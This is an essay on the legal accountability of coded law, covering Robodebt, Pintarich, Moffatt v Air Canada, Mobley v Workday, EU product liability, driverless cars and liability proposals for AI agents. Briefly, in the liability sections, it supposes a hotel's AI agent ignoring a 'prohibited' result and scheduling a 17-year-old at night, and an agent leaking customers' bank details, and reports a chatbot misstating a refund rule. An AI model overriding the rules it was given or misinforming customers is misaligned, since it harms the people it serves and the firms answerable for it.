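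AI models now do some of the interpreting that engineers do when they code law. *Evaluation as Due Process*, by Ho, Martin and colleagues, mentions a state agency that claimed its AI system for benefits had "taught itself" all the state's eligibility rules. If that is accurate, no identifiable person chose how to read the rules, and there may be no list of those readings to review. A model that drafts code for lawyers to check is easier to supervise. But if many agencies use the same model, its usual reading of a common phrase could spread among them, as happens when a vendor reuses code, but with no contract to show the connection. The code still stays fixed once the model has written it, so a lawyer can find a faulty line and challenge it.

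### Keeping the reading open to challenge

The simplest safeguard is to write down each choice. Suppose the tax office took so long to register a carer that the tax year ended first. Was that person a "registered carer" during the year? An entry in a public log might look like this:

```
Provision:    section 12(2), "registered carer"
Question:     does registration run from the application
              or from the entry in the register?
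Choice:       from the entry
Reason:       ordinary meaning; no court decision
Approved by:  tax office legal team
Coded rule:   s12_2
```

A carer who receives a £900 bill can now see that somebody considered the question and can argue for the other answer. If a court agrees with the carer, the office knows which rule to change. The log would not have caught Colorado's income limits, because the programmers did not realise they had made a choice. Only testing could have caught them. Citron wants independent policy experts to write test cases with expected results, and agencies to run them before launch and after every change. Colorado tried its system in a few counties for 20 days before extending it statewide.

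Publishing the code lets outsiders look for errors that the tests missed. Citron would make publication a condition of public funding, with exceptions for security systems. Most claimants cannot read code, but a charity or a legal aid lawyer could read it for many of them. Diver warns that code written to resemble English may mislead people about what it is, since a reader could mistake one interpretation of the statute for the statute itself. A clear label and a link to the binding text would reduce that risk.

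When the program asks a person for a judgement, that person must be free to disagree with it, which is hard to ensure. Citron cites research in which people who had learned about automation bias scrutinised a computer's suggestions more closely, and proposes that officials who hear appeals receive such training. They should also explain in writing how far they relied on the computer. An appeal would be worth little if the official only entered the same facts into the same program. Claimants should not have to fit their arguments into the program's categories either. Hildebrandt wants people to be able to object that a result is unreasonable in the circumstances, even if the form has no box for that objection.

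Citron also distinguishes between correcting a mistake and making a new rule. An agency can remove an unlawful income limit as soon as it finds one. But she argues that it should propose a rule publicly and invite comments before asking people whether they are beggars. She suggests that agencies might also decline to automate any policy that skipped this procedure. That would be too strict for the hundreds of minor choices coders make about dates, but it suits any choice that takes a benefit away from a whole group.

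Legislators have the best claim to make the important choices, but few of them could review code. Crawford doubts that they even read all the complex statutes they pass. Barraclough and colleagues want the New Zealand parliament to give more guidance on how to judge whether an automated system, including its interpretation of the law, is reliable. For new laws, it would be more direct to attach worked examples of the disputed points to the bill. Members of parliament can understand the sentence "A child born on 31 August reaches the age of four and a half on the last day of February" without reading any code. They can then approve the answer or change it before the law takes effect, so the coder doesn't have to choose one.

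## Who is legally responsible when coded law goes wrong

Worked examples in a bill can settle some disputed points, but some coded law will still be wrong, and software will misuse some that is right. People who lose money or suffer injury as a result need somebody to sue. They cannot sue an AI agent, because, as Kolt notes, it is not a legal person. The possible defendants depend on what went wrong:

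| What went wrong | Example | Possible defendants | What the claimant has to show |
|---|---|---|---|
| The official code misstates the law | The tax program charges an exempt carer £900 | The state, or less often the vendor that wrote the code | No legal basis for the charge; for damages, also carelessness or bad faith |
| A firm's software misapplies correct code | A payroll system uses last year's tax threshold | The firm, or its software supplier | A wrong result, and a breach of a contract, a statute or a duty of care |
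| An AI system ignores the code | The hotel's agent texts 17-year-old Leah to work until 23:30 | The hotel, or the agent's maker | That the hotel answers for the agent; against the maker, a defect or carelessness |
| A system follows the code exactly and still does unlawful harm | A car keeps the minimum legal gap on ice and hits the car in front | The insurer, the maker or the operator | Breach of some other duty, or a defect |

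The carer would usually struggle to win a claim against the vendor. The vendor's contract is with the tax office, so she would have to show that it also owed her a duty of care, and courts are reluctant to impose one when the loss is only financial. The tax office may be able to recover its own losses under that contract, but the carer's main claim is against the state, and an Australian case shows how much she might have to prove.

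### Robodebt

From July 2015 to November 2019, the Australian government used an automated system, later known as Robodebt, to recover overpaid social security benefits. It compared the income people had reported each fortnight with their annual income in tax records.

Suppose Maya has no work for the first 13 fortnights of the tax year and claims benefits. She then finds a job that pays A$2,000 a fortnight for the other 13. She correctly reports no income while on benefits, and the tax office records A$26,000 for the year. Robodebt spreads this evenly:

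A$26,000 ÷ 26 = A$1,000 per fortnight

The system therefore treats Maya as having hidden A$1,000 of earnings in every fortnight she claimed. To simplify the real income test, suppose that her benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar she earns above A$200 a fortnight. The system calculates an overpayment of 0.5 × (1,000 − 200) = A$400 a fortnight, or A$5,200 over 13 fortnights, although she owes nothing.

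The average is accurate for someone who earns the same wage all year, but many people on benefits have casual or seasonal work. Peter Whiteford, an expert witness at the later inquiry, added in The Conversation that it works particularly badly for students, because the academic year and the tax year don't match.

The system sent people like Maya requests to explain the difference. If they did not reply, or could not find enough payslips and bank statements, sometimes years old, it treated the averaged figures as true and raised a debt.

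The Social Security Act based benefits on a person's income in each fortnight, and an average does not show what anyone earned in a particular fortnight. Murphy (2021), in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)*, declared benefit debts invalid where the government had relied solely on averaged tax data, without other evidence of a steady wage. The government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people, and collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them.

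#### How far the code was at fault

Witt and colleagues attribute Robodebt to legal errors "inadvertently encoded in the system". "Inadvertently" is hard to reconcile with what officials knew. In late 2014, lawyers at the Department of Social Services warned that averaging might not be consistent with the legislation. According to LSJ, an Australian legal magazine, the department raised the need to change the law throughout January and February 2015. A minute to the minister also mentioned this need. But by 3 March, the proposal going to Cabinet said that no legislation was required. Beach (2026), in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, quotes the Royal Commission's finding that the proposal avoided the problem "by the simple expedient of not mentioning averaging".

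The unlawful formula was therefore a policy choice. A programmer who implemented it perfectly would have produced the same debts.

Automation did make the policy much more harmful. BTW Media points out that averaging was older than Robodebt, and that officials had already used tax data to look for mismatches. Robodebt did this on a far larger scale and made recipients find the evidence. It also raised a debt when a recipient didn't reply, much as the invented tax program denies carer status to a carer who is missing from the register. Somebody had to write that default into the software, but it too followed from the policy.

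Better encoding might have exposed the fault, but officials could have ignored it. A faithful version of the income test would use the income from each fortnight, and a coder who had to link every line to a provision would have found none that allowed dividing annual income by 26. The officials already had legal advice about this gap, and they left averaging out of the Cabinet proposal.

They also had later warnings. By the end of May 2017, a tribunal had rejected averaging in about 29 cases, but the government did not appeal and kept using it. In April 2017, the Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about public bodies, had concluded that the system complied with the law. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that one senior official had intentionally misled the Ombudsman, and that another had misled the Department of Social Services in 2015. The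 Commission cleared the other four people it investigated. It did not refer the two officials for prosecution, because it lacked enough admissible evidence.

#### What the claimants had to prove

The government conceded a test case in November 2019 and later promised to refund the money, so the first class action was mainly about interest on the refunds. The strongest claim was for unjust enrichment, which required people to show that the government had taken their money without a legal basis. The negligence claim was weaker because Justice Murphy doubted that the government owed them a duty of care. He approved a settlement of A$112 million in 2021. At the time, he saw little evidence that officials had known the scheme was unlawful.

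The Royal Commission then published thousands of documents, many of which the claimants had never seen. Two claimants sought to reopen the settlement and add a claim for misfeasance in public office. Beach explains that this requires an official to exceed their powers, either knowingly or with reckless indifference to whether they are doing so. The official must also intend or foresee harm to the claimant, or be reckless about it, and the act must cause damage. The government settled before a trial, so no court decided whether any official had committed this wrong.

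On 23 June 2026 Beach approved a further settlement of up to A$548.5 million, including A$475 million in compensation. People who repaid money they did not owe can take a fixed A$1,750 without proving a loss, or ask for an individual assessment, which may lead to a much larger payment, for example for psychiatric illness. The last payments should arrive by July 2028. According to SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026), about 125,000 people had registered, and Robodebt has cost the government more than A$2.4 billion.

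*Robodebt class action funder goes to appeals court over payout* (Caulfield, 2026) reports that the case's funder, which was due A$35 million of the compensation, appealed in August. *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free* (AAP News) describes a plan to exempt the payments from tax and benefit income tests, and *Knox Class Action (Facilitation) Bill 2026* (OPAX, 2026) records that the bill passed in September.

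The second settlement depended on evidence of what officials knew, and an honest coding mistake would leave no such evidence. If a programmer misread section 12 of the invented tax act and the tax office charged an exempt carer £900, she could expect to get the £900 back, perhaps with interest. If paying it made her miss her rent and lose her flat, she would probably get no compensation for that unless she could prove a duty of care.

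#### Reforms

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended a consistent legal framework for automated government services. Departments would explain automated decisions in plain language, give people a clear way to seek a review, and make their business rules and algorithms available to independent experts. The commission also proposed a body to audit these systems.

Two of its less technical recommendations address what went wrong more directly. One is that legal advice about whether a proposal needs legislation should go to Cabinet with the proposal. The other is that the tribunal should publish first-instance decisions that raise significant points of social security law. Published code would have helped outsiders spot the averaging, but these two changes would have made it harder for ministers and officials to overlook the legal objection.

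The government accepted, at least in principle, all 56 recommendations it counted, according to iTnews' *Gov considers automated decision-making laws*. Changes to the budget process and to dealings with the Ombudsman are in place, but a general law on automated decisions has taken longer. iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making* reported only in July 2026 that the Attorney-General would lead the work. In September, independent MP Kate Chaney introduced her own bill. It would require agencies to assess risks and explain decisions, and would generally bar them from automating discretionary judgements, according to OPAX's summary, *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026* (2026).

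### When a computer's output is a decision

A person can challenge an agency's decision, or hold the agency to it, only if the agency has made one. In 2014 the Australian Taxation Office sent a taxpayer named Pintarich a letter agreeing to accept a lump sum of about A$839,000, which it said included interest. He paid it, but the office later claimed that he still owed interest. An officer had entered details into a program that produced the letter from a template, and had not seen the letter before it went out.

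In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), a federal appeal court ruled against Pintarich by two to one. The majority held that a decision needs both a mental process of reaching a conclusion and an outward expression of it, and no officer had concluded that he need not pay the interest. Justice Kerr dissented because he thought this view of decision-making no longer matched how governments work.

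Kerr's view seems better suited to coded law. Under the majority's test, an agency can disown a computer-generated letter after somebody has acted on it, even though the recipient cannot know whether an official thought about it first. The test could also work against the agency, because a demand that no official decided to make might not be a valid decision either.

Some statutes avoid the problem by treating a computer's decision as an official's. Australia's Social Security (Administration) Act 1999 does this for computer programs under the control of the department's Secretary, and Britain's Social Security Act 1998 has a similar rule. Under such laws, a claimant can tell whose decision to challenge, but the decision can still be wrong. BTW Media notes that under Robodebt, the debt still had to arise under social security law.

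Australia's Migration Act lets the minister replace a program's decision with one more favourable to the applicant if the program was not working correctly. This is a sensible default for coded law, because the agency chose the program and the applicant had no way to check it.

### Relying on official code

A person can also lose money by trusting official code before any agency has made a decision. Suppose the tax office's online program shows a carer that she owes nothing on £60,000 because the code omits the £50,000 limit on the exemption. She spends the money, and a year later the office asks for £10,000.

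She will probably have to pay the tax. In *Office of Personnel Management v Richmond* (1990), a retired American navy welder asked a government office how much he could earn without losing his disability pension. The office gave him an out-of-date rule, and he lost six months of payments. The US Supreme Court refused to order the government to pay, because officials cannot authorise spending that Congress has not approved. English courts sometimes hold a public body to a clear promise, but they are generally unwilling to make it act outside its legal powers.

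She has a better chance of avoiding a penalty. Australian taxpayers who reasonably rely on the tax office's guidance in good faith generally owe the correct tax, but no penalty or interest. If she were prosecuted, some countries would protect her too. Canadian courts can stop a case if the accused considered whether the act was legal, obtained reasonable but wrong advice from an appropriate official, and relied on it. English law has no general defence of this kind, though relying on official advice may reduce a sentence or, in an extreme case, make the prosecution an abuse of process.

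A carer who wanted damages for the bad advice would have to show that the tax office took responsibility for the answer and that relying on it was reasonable. A notice that the code is only explanatory would weaken her case on both points. She would also need to prove what answer the program gave her, so public tools should let users save a dated copy of the answer, with the facts they entered and the version of the code used.

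None of these protections would help a hotel whose AI agent gave an official rules engine the wrong age for Leah, because the code itself was right.

### Companies that blame their software

In *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024), a passenger whose grandmother had died asked the airline's chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It told him he could apply within 90 days of buying the ticket. A linked page on the airline's website gave the correct rule, which did not allow claims after travel. The airline refused the refund and, according to the tribunal, suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions.

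The British Columbia tribunal rejected this argument and found negligent misrepresentation. Moffatt had to show that the airline owed him a duty of care, that it carelessly gave him misleading information, and that he reasonably relied on it and lost money. Having the right rule on another page did not excuse the airline, because a customer has no reason to check one part of a website against another. He received about C$650 in damages, plus interest and fees.

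The decision does not bind other courts, but its reasoning should apply whenever a company's AI system contradicts a rule the company has stated correctly elsewhere. The hotel could not escape liability for employing Leah at night by proving that its rules engine had returned "prohibited". It might then claim against the agent's supplier, though software contracts often cap the supplier's liability.

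A supplier may also be liable directly to the people its software affects. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, says he applied for more than 100 jobs through the recruitment platform Workday and every employer rejected him. He claims its screening tools discriminated by race, age and disability. In July 2024, a federal judge in California allowed him to argue in *Mobley v Workday* that the company had acted as the employers' agent. She dismissed his claim of intentional discrimination but let him pursue his claim that the tools disproportionately excluded protected groups.

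The judge relied on Mobley's allegation that Workday took part in decisions by recommending some candidates and rejecting others. She distinguished this from software that applies an employer's criteria by rote. The distinction may protect a supplier whose rules engine only applies the rules it receives, but it would not protect an employer whose rules are discriminatory. The 2024 ruling let the case continue, and the 2025 ruling let older applicants join it as a group, but neither established that the tools discriminated.

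### Product liability and official code

When software causes physical harm in the European Union, the victim may not have to prove carelessness. Directive 2024/2853 on product liability, which covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, expressly treats software as a product. Blycha and colleagues note that it extends strict liability to makers of defective software and components. The claimant must prove damage, a defect and a causal link between them. A court can presume a defect if the maker fails to disclose relevant evidence or the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the harm that occurred.

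The directive covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property that is not used only for business, and the loss of private data. It does not cover financial loss or discrimination alone. Robodebt and Mobley's complaint would therefore fall outside it. So would most mistakes in tax and benefits code, which makes the directive much more relevant to cars and drones.

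A government that publishes its code for free is unlikely to be liable as a manufacturer. The directive excludes free, open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, and its preamble treats source code alone as information rather than a product. But a carmaker that builds the same code into a product it sells can be liable for the result. The directive also covers digital services that a product needs in order to work, and the preamble gives traffic data for a navigation system as an example.

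A maker has a defence if the defect is "due to compliance of the product with legal requirements". Explanatory code could rarely support this defence. A maker who follows code that misstates the law has complied with the code, not with a legal requirement. If the code is accurate, the defence rests on the law itself, and the code is at most evidence of what the law requires.

Even an accurate rule does not excuse makers if the rule left them free to build something safer. For example, the UN minimum gap of 27 m at 60 km/h does not stop a maker from programming a car to leave 50 m on ice. If the car kept only 27 m on ice and crashed, the crash would be due to the maker's choice, not to the law.

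A manufacturer would have a much stronger defence if a statute required every car to obey an official data feed and the feed sent a car the wrong way down a one-way street. An injured person might then have to sue the authority that supplied the data and prove that it was careless. A legislature that makes code binding on manufacturers should therefore also provide compensation for people injured by mistakes in the code.

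### Driverless cars

Britain treats compensation for an injury separately from punishment for breaking traffic law. Under the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, the insurer pays if an insured car causes an accident while driving itself. The victim does not have to find a defect or work out whether the software, the official data or a sensor was wrong. The insurer can then try to recover the money from whoever was responsible.

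Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a company must take responsibility for each self-driving vehicle that the government authorises. The person in the driving seat is generally immune from prosecution for how the car drives itself, but keeps other duties, such as having insurance. If the car does something that would be an offence if a human were driving, the regulator can fine the company or order it to fix the problem. A car counts as driving "legally" under the Act if its risk of committing such infractions is acceptably low. In 2025, the government planned to have the full scheme working in the second half of 2027.

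Suppose a self-driving car hits a pedestrian at 40 mph because a council was a week late in uploading its new 30 mph limit. The pedestrian claims from the car's insurer. The regulator can ask why the company relied on the data without having the car read road signs. The insurer might claim against the council, but the council would point out that its digital record is not a legal document. This arrangement seems fair to the pedestrian, who is paid before anyone settles who was at fault.

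California law had a simpler gap. In September 2025, police in San Bruno stopped a Waymo taxi for an illegal U-turn but could not issue a ticket because it had no driver. Since July 2026, a state law has let officers send the manufacturer a *notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance*. The manufacturer must pass the notice to the Department of Motor Vehicles, which can investigate and restrict or suspend the manufacturer's permit.

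The notice carries no fine of its own, though a fine of a few hundred dollars would affect a large company far less than losing a permit. But the system depends on the department noticing patterns and acting on them. It also does nothing directly for an injured person, who normally still has to bring a claim for negligence or a defective product.

### Proposals for AI agents

#### A duty to design agents to follow the law

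*Law-Following AI* argues that agents should be designed to obey the law. Kolt and colleagues note that statutes in California and New York already refer to AI conduct that would be a serious crime, such as murder or extortion, if a human committed it. A general duty to design agents that obey the law would go much further. If the hotel's agent employed Leah illegally, she or an inspector could ask what its maker had done to prevent such bookings.

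It is hard to decide how much the law should require of the maker. If the maker had to prevent every unlawful act, it would be liable for almost anything, since no current training method can guarantee obedience. A duty to take reasonable steps might achieve little until courts or regulators decide which steps count. Kolt and colleagues acknowledge that legal concepts such as intent do not fit AI systems well, and they say that designing AI to follow the law does not replace regulating the companies that build and use it.

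Courts may develop part of such a duty from existing law. Blycha and colleagues describe a lawsuit that California filed against OpenAI on 16 November 2026, after several alleged cyberattacks involving the company's agents and models. The state alleges that OpenAI endangered the public by developing and testing highly capable models without adequate safeguards.

#### Registration

Registration would link each agent to a person or company responsible for it. Blycha and colleagues would require this before an agent takes part in significant economic activity, and compare it to registering a company or a vehicle. They also describe Kevin Werbach's tiered scheme, in which basic registration gives an agent an identifier, standard registration records who deployed it and what it may do, and full registration adds a bond that could pay claims. The EU already requires providers to register many high-risk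 AI systems, but registration does not control what a system does afterwards.

A register would be most useful for an *orphan agent*, whose owner has died, dissolved the company or never given a real name. In court cases so far, the defendant has been easy to find. It was clear, for example, that Air Canada ran its chatbot. Criminals would also be the least likely to register, and Blycha and colleagues accept that the benefit depends on the share of agents that are registered. They propose that registered parties refuse to deal with unregistered agents, but this would help only once enough parties had joined.

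A register of AI agents would not determine who has to pay for the harm they cause. Blycha and colleagues hope that a record of an agent's permitted actions will stop its owner from claiming that its conduct was unforeseeable, but they concede that courts judge foreseeability objectively, so an owner cannot settle what was foreseeable by writing a document. Requiring registration seems reasonable for agents that can spend large sums or control dangerous equipment, but extending it to every shopping assistant would create a lot of paperwork for little benefit.

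#### Strict liability

Strict liability would make whoever deploys an AI agent pay for the harm it does, without proof of carelessness. One argument for it comes from agency law, where a principal's liability can depend on how much control it has over the agent. Blycha and colleagues report Kolt's point that this may reward owners for not controlling their AI agents at all. Strict liability would remove that incentive, and victims would not have to reconstruct what happened inside the model.

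It could also make a small firm pay for a fault it could not see or fix. If a model update makes the hotel's agent leak customers' bank details, the developer is better placed than the hotel to prevent another leak. Blycha and colleagues warn that firms may avoid agents if they cannot manage or insure the risk. Kolt proposes dividing liability according to who could have prevented the harm and who can afford to repair it. This is fairer to the companies, but the victim may have to wait for compensation while they argue over who is liable.

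Under a compromise based on the British insurance rule for cars, the deployer's insurer would pay first and then claim against the developer. The rule works for cars because insurance is compulsory and a crash is easy to recognise. It would be harder to apply to an agent that sends misleading investment forecasts to thousands of people. A legislature could start with physical injury and unauthorised payments, where the harm is clearer and insurers can estimate the cost.

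#### Safe harbours for official code

A safe harbour would protect a firm that used the current official code on accurate facts, even if the code turned out to be wrong. This would encourage firms to use the code and would be fairer than punishing them for the state's mistake, though the mistake would still cost somebody money.

Suppose the official wage code omits an increase of 50p an hour for workers under 18, and the hotel underpays Leah for 100 hours. A complete safe harbour for employers who follow the code would leave her £50 short. American law has long had a similar rule for federal minimum wages and overtime. An employer that relied in good faith on the responsible official's written interpretation has a full defence, even if a court later finds the interpretation wrong, so the worker bears the loss.

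A safe harbour also gives explanatory code some of the force of law, because a firm can safely follow the code even where the statute requires something else. Firms would have less reason to check the code, and some might knowingly keep relying on errors that favoured them.

A narrower protection would avoid most of these problems. The hotel would still pay Leah the £50, but it would owe no fine. The protection would end once the hotel knew of the error or the government published a correction, and the hotel would have to keep a record of the facts and the version of the code it used. Where a firm could not put things right so cheaply, the government could compensate the person who lost out. The government has so far resisted promises like that, but without one, others would bear the losses from relying on its code.
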